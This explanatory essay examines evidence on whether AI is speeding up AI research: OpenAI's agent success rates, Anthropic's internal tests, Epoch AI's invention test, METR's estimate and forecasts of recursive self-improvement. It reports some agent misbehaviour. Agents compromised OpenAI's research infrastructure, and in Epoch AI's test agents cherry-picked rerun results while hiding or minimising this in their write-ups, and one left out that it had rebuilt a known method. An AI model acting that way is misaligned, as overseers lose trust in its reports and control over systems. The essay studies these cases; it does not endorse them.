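The part in square brackets is the return to research. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, this return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

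For *C*, they use the exponential of Epoch AI's capability score, so one extra point on the score is a fixed proportional increase in capability. Data on past models give an *ε*(*C*, *A*) of about 6.5, which means tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The condition becomes 1 × *ε*(*R*, *C*) × 6.5 > 1, so *ε*(*R*, *C*) must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Opus 4.8 was one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

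The observed figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, which is an increase of about 9% per point over 16 points. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold increase.

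Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also think a gain in people's productivity overstates the gain in research effort, because people are only one input. The calculation also combines an estimate for Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview would score higher than Opus 4.8, the return per point is even lower.

But the conclusion is less certain than it seems, because it depends on how fast efficiency has been growing. The threefold estimate dates from 2024. The same paper lists a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI of tenfold a year, which counts every stage of model development. The table shows the left-hand side of the condition under both estimates, assuming research effort still triples each year.

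| Yearly growth in efficiency | AI makes staff 2× as productive | AI makes staff 4× as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10× | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the two highest estimates exceeds 1, and there are good reasons to doubt the fourfold estimate. Research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold lately, which would lower every number in the table. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, one plausible change to one input more than doubles the result, so the calculation can't rule out that the condition is close to being met.

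The result is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the median answer rose from twice as productive with Opus 4.6 in February to four times as productive with Mythos Preview in March. If both answers were accurate, productivity doubled between the two models, which would pass the 15% threshold if they were less than about 4.5 points apart. The surveys were small and recorded the impressions of two different groups, so they can't establish that this happened, but they fit Cunningham and colleagues' view that the feedback has been getting stronger.

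In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They thought bottlenecks might make an acceleration fade, but did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A burst that ends

A real acceleration could also stop. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up while AI improved that process and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other one too. Some improvements are also inherently limited. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

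Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of models. They therefore think AI's narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, are more likely to accelerate soon than its broad usefulness in the economy. Each of a company's releases could speed up the next while its customers saw only modest gains in most of their work.

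Revenue could keep such a burst going, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in a simulation of the whole economy. When AI was assumed to do all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the simulated economy reached a singularity within six years. This result is for full automation of software research, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that today's partial automation is probably too weak.

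But the economic loop is slower, because companies have to build data centers and find power for them. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Cowen had this kind of delay in mind when he listed energy and compute, and it affects a company's internal research as much as its releases.

The most important number, how much research effort each extra point of capability adds, also has the least evidence behind it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial in which some researchers at an AI company get a more capable model than others. They also ask AI companies to publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI models, which they found no data on.

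## How much AI research AI has done since

In February, outsiders had little evidence besides OpenAI's list of jobs it had given Codex and Anthropic's figures for the percentage of its code written by AI. Both companies have since measured how often their AI succeeds at research tasks, and outside groups have run their own tests.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI published two reports with the main title *Research acceleration*, the first on September 6, 2026, and the second on November 18.

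For the November report, the company estimated how often agents finished a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

The rise may be only partly due to better models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, and people who work with agents for months presumably learn which ones to do themselves. The grading is uncertain too. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI excluded unclear outcomes. OpenAI updated its method for November.

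A success rate below 50% can still save time, because a researcher can throw away a bad answer. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and checking the agent's answer takes half an hour. At a 23% success rate, delegating saves an average of 0.23 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes. At 46% it saves 53 minutes, almost five times as much. But if checking takes an hour and a half, delegating wastes time even at 46%.

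The rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

In February, OpenAI said Codex had monitored a training run and worked on how the company served the model. The 79% makes the monitoring claim more believable, though it comes from much stronger models. The figure closest to the release is March's 23%, which means agents failed or needed help on more than three-quarters of two- to four-hour tasks. Researchers therefore probably had to watch GPT-5.3-Codex closely when it helped them.

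Some successes can be valuable even when the success rate is low. The rules GPT-5.5 wrote in April for spreading work across GPUs were also part of serving models.

### How much the agents are worth to researchers

Cunningham and colleagues could not find data on spending, but OpenAI's figures for agent use are a close substitute. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In October the median was $2,400. Part of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

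Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This figure measures running time rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a wrong idea still adds a full workday to the total.

In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each does the work of about 1.7 people. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, a researcher with 5.7 of them would do the work of 6.7 people, and the team could give up 85% of its staff. The answers are only impressions, but they suggest that OpenAI's researchers value an agent's day at far less than a person's.

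### An automated research intern

In the September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Whether the "intern" label fits depends on how much help an intern may have. In the six months before the report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. In October, a month after the announcement, agents finished only 35% of such tasks alone. Human interns also need help, so the label is defensible, but it implies much less capability than Anthropic's threshold for Opus 4.6, which required a model to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work.

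OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research, using Epoch AI's list of stages. In January most of the output was code. By August agents were producing more of everything, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. People set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a model. On the three questions from Mowshowitz's reader, people still set the objective and authorized deployment, while agents did more of the work in between.

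OpenAI also lost some research time because of the agents. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Cowen's list of delays did not include misbehaving agents, and the problem could grow as companies give agents more of the work. Around the time of the September report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

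### Anthropic's research tests

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every model it releases. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The average speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026.

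Opus 4.6 had already achieved a 34-fold speedup in February on what appears to be the same test, so much of the rise had happened by then. Anthropic warned against reading the multiples as real training speedups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Many engineers have usually worked on the code for training a large model already, so nobody could make it 52 times as fast.

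Anthropic also tested its models' judgment. It found 129 moments in its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

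With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The selection of cases matters more than the margin of error, because all 129 were moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time.

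Together, the two results show how far the models were from having better judgment than the researchers. Let *q* be the share of all decisions that are like the first group. Mythos Preview's suggestion would win more than half the time overall only if

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) > 0.5

Mythos Preview would have been the better guide only if *q* were above 0.68, meaning that more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were poor. That is hard to believe of people who build leading AI models. But Mythos Preview could already have been useful as a second opinion when a project was stuck.

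### When agents ran whole projects

In April, Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap.

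Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% by proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings with one another. They worked a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents may have found something that worked mainly in the setting where they were scored.

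### Epoch AI's test of invention

The supervision project was safety research, which doesn't necessarily make the next model more capable. In October Epoch AI published a test of whether AI agents can invent techniques that do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how each agent tried to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, without having seen the recent paper that introduced it. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. It had to think of an idea, implement it, analyze the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

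On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training involves some randomness, so this makes a useless method look good. The best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the true mean, even if nothing has improved. The transcripts show that both agents recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol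 left its reruns out.

This dishonesty reduces the value of the agents' other work too. In the example of the three-hour task, delegating saved time because checking took only half an hour. If a researcher has to look for hidden reruns and rediscovered old ideas in every write-up, checking can take more time than the agent saved.

By the time Epoch AI finished, two newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. For them, the task tested whether they could make a known idea work rather than invent one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original result, and Fable 5 didn't match it even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. This suggests the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as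 well as coming up with one.

Epoch AI's test used only one paper, and an agent that failed to rediscover SDPO might do better on another problem. Most human researchers could not have invented SDPO on demand either. The standard is high, but an AI would have to meet it before it could replace the people who find new training methods.

### Where the agents succeed

The table puts the main results side by side.

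| Task | What the agents received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code (Anthropic) | Code, a goal and correctness checks | About 52×, against 4× for a person in 4–8 hours |
| Supervising a stronger model (Anthropic) | A problem and scoring rules | 97% of the gap, against 23% for two people |
| Monitoring training runs (OpenAI) | A run to watch | 79% success |
| Writing code that serves models (OpenAI) | An assignment | 25% success |
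| Inventing a training method (Epoch AI) | A goal, a baseline and a way to score | 15% of the human gain at best |
| Choosing the next research step (Anthropic) | The work so far | Beat weak human choices 64% of the time, strong ones about 20% |

Agents do best when people have set the goal and a computer can easily check the answer, because an agent can then try hundreds of variations and keep what works. They do worst when the task needs a new idea or good judgment about which direction to take. This fits how companies train them, since reinforcement learning also works best when a computer can check the answers.

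But a clear goal and a score aren't enough, since Epoch AI's agents had both and still failed. One difference is that the agents in Anthropic's supervision project had to beat what two people did in a week, which is much easier than matching a method good enough to publish. Checking also took more work for Epoch AI's agents, because each new training method needed a training run and random variation made the results less clear. The low rate for serving code is harder to explain, because speed and errors are easy to measure. Perhaps such code has to fit into a large system that an agent sees only part of.

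People at OpenAI described the same division of labor. In interviews for the November report, they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. If that is accurate, it goes well beyond anything OpenAI attributed to Codex in February. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that their ideas would remain better than AI's.

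### METR's estimate of the overall effect

Success on separate tasks doesn't show how much faster the whole company works. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, trying to estimate this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

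METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speedup. Anthropic is moving at about 1.9 times its old pace. If AI's added help accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, then without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. On these figures, AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is a large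 effect, but well short of the five- to tenfold increase Cowen had imagined.

The best evidence that AI now speeds up AI research comes from METR, but METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part than AI in the acceleration of late 2025. That was when Anthropic was developing Opus 4.6, and it is the period that Cowen and Mowshowitz were writing about.

The finding applies to well-specified tasks, the kind agents do best on. News coverage tended to omit this limit. According to the description of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The description doesn't mention the kind of task.

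Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The next estimate will not necessarily be better. METR's own testers concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

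### Forecasts of full automation

Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research and development would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Anthropic's tests support his view that AI already does routine engineering well. Epoch AI's result is harder to reconcile with his argument that AI can advance the field without much originality. That argument depends on AI being good at carrying out known ideas, and Epoch AI's agents struggled to carry one out. But his forecast leaves more than two years for improvement, and OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

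Mowshowitz has become more alarmed since February, when he welcomed readers to recursive self-improvement. Nine months later, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called METR's result unsurprising and wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. He was describing a stronger version than the one he had welcomed in February.

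He conceded that data from public models alone would support a less dramatic reading, that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on data from models that Anthropic has not released. He noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasters who had to raise their estimates this much may still be too cautious, or they may be overreacting to a single report.

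Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude leads had reached 26% by August. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated that trend and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps come close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is as easy to automate as the work Claude has already taken over, but Epoch AI's results suggest that it is harder.

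The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind during the autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers might be a couple of years away, or possibly only a couple of months. He based this partly on AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The analogy with AI research is limited because a computer can't check a research idea the way it checks a proof. Testing an idea about training may take an expensive run, and even then the result can be noise.

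Others were not persuaded. Nathan Lambert had argued on Interconnects in March that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff, and METR's twofold figure is compatible with that view if the pace now levels off. In September the futurist Ramez Naam made a skeptic's case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam 2026). Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* a November trial in which Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its capability ranking.

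Owen and Bye judged in October that AI was still "far from automating AI R&D", though they thought recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. They plan to expand their test and repeat it. An agent that invented a method as good as a new paper's, and described it honestly, would be much better evidence for Clark's forecast than another rise in the share of code that AI writes.
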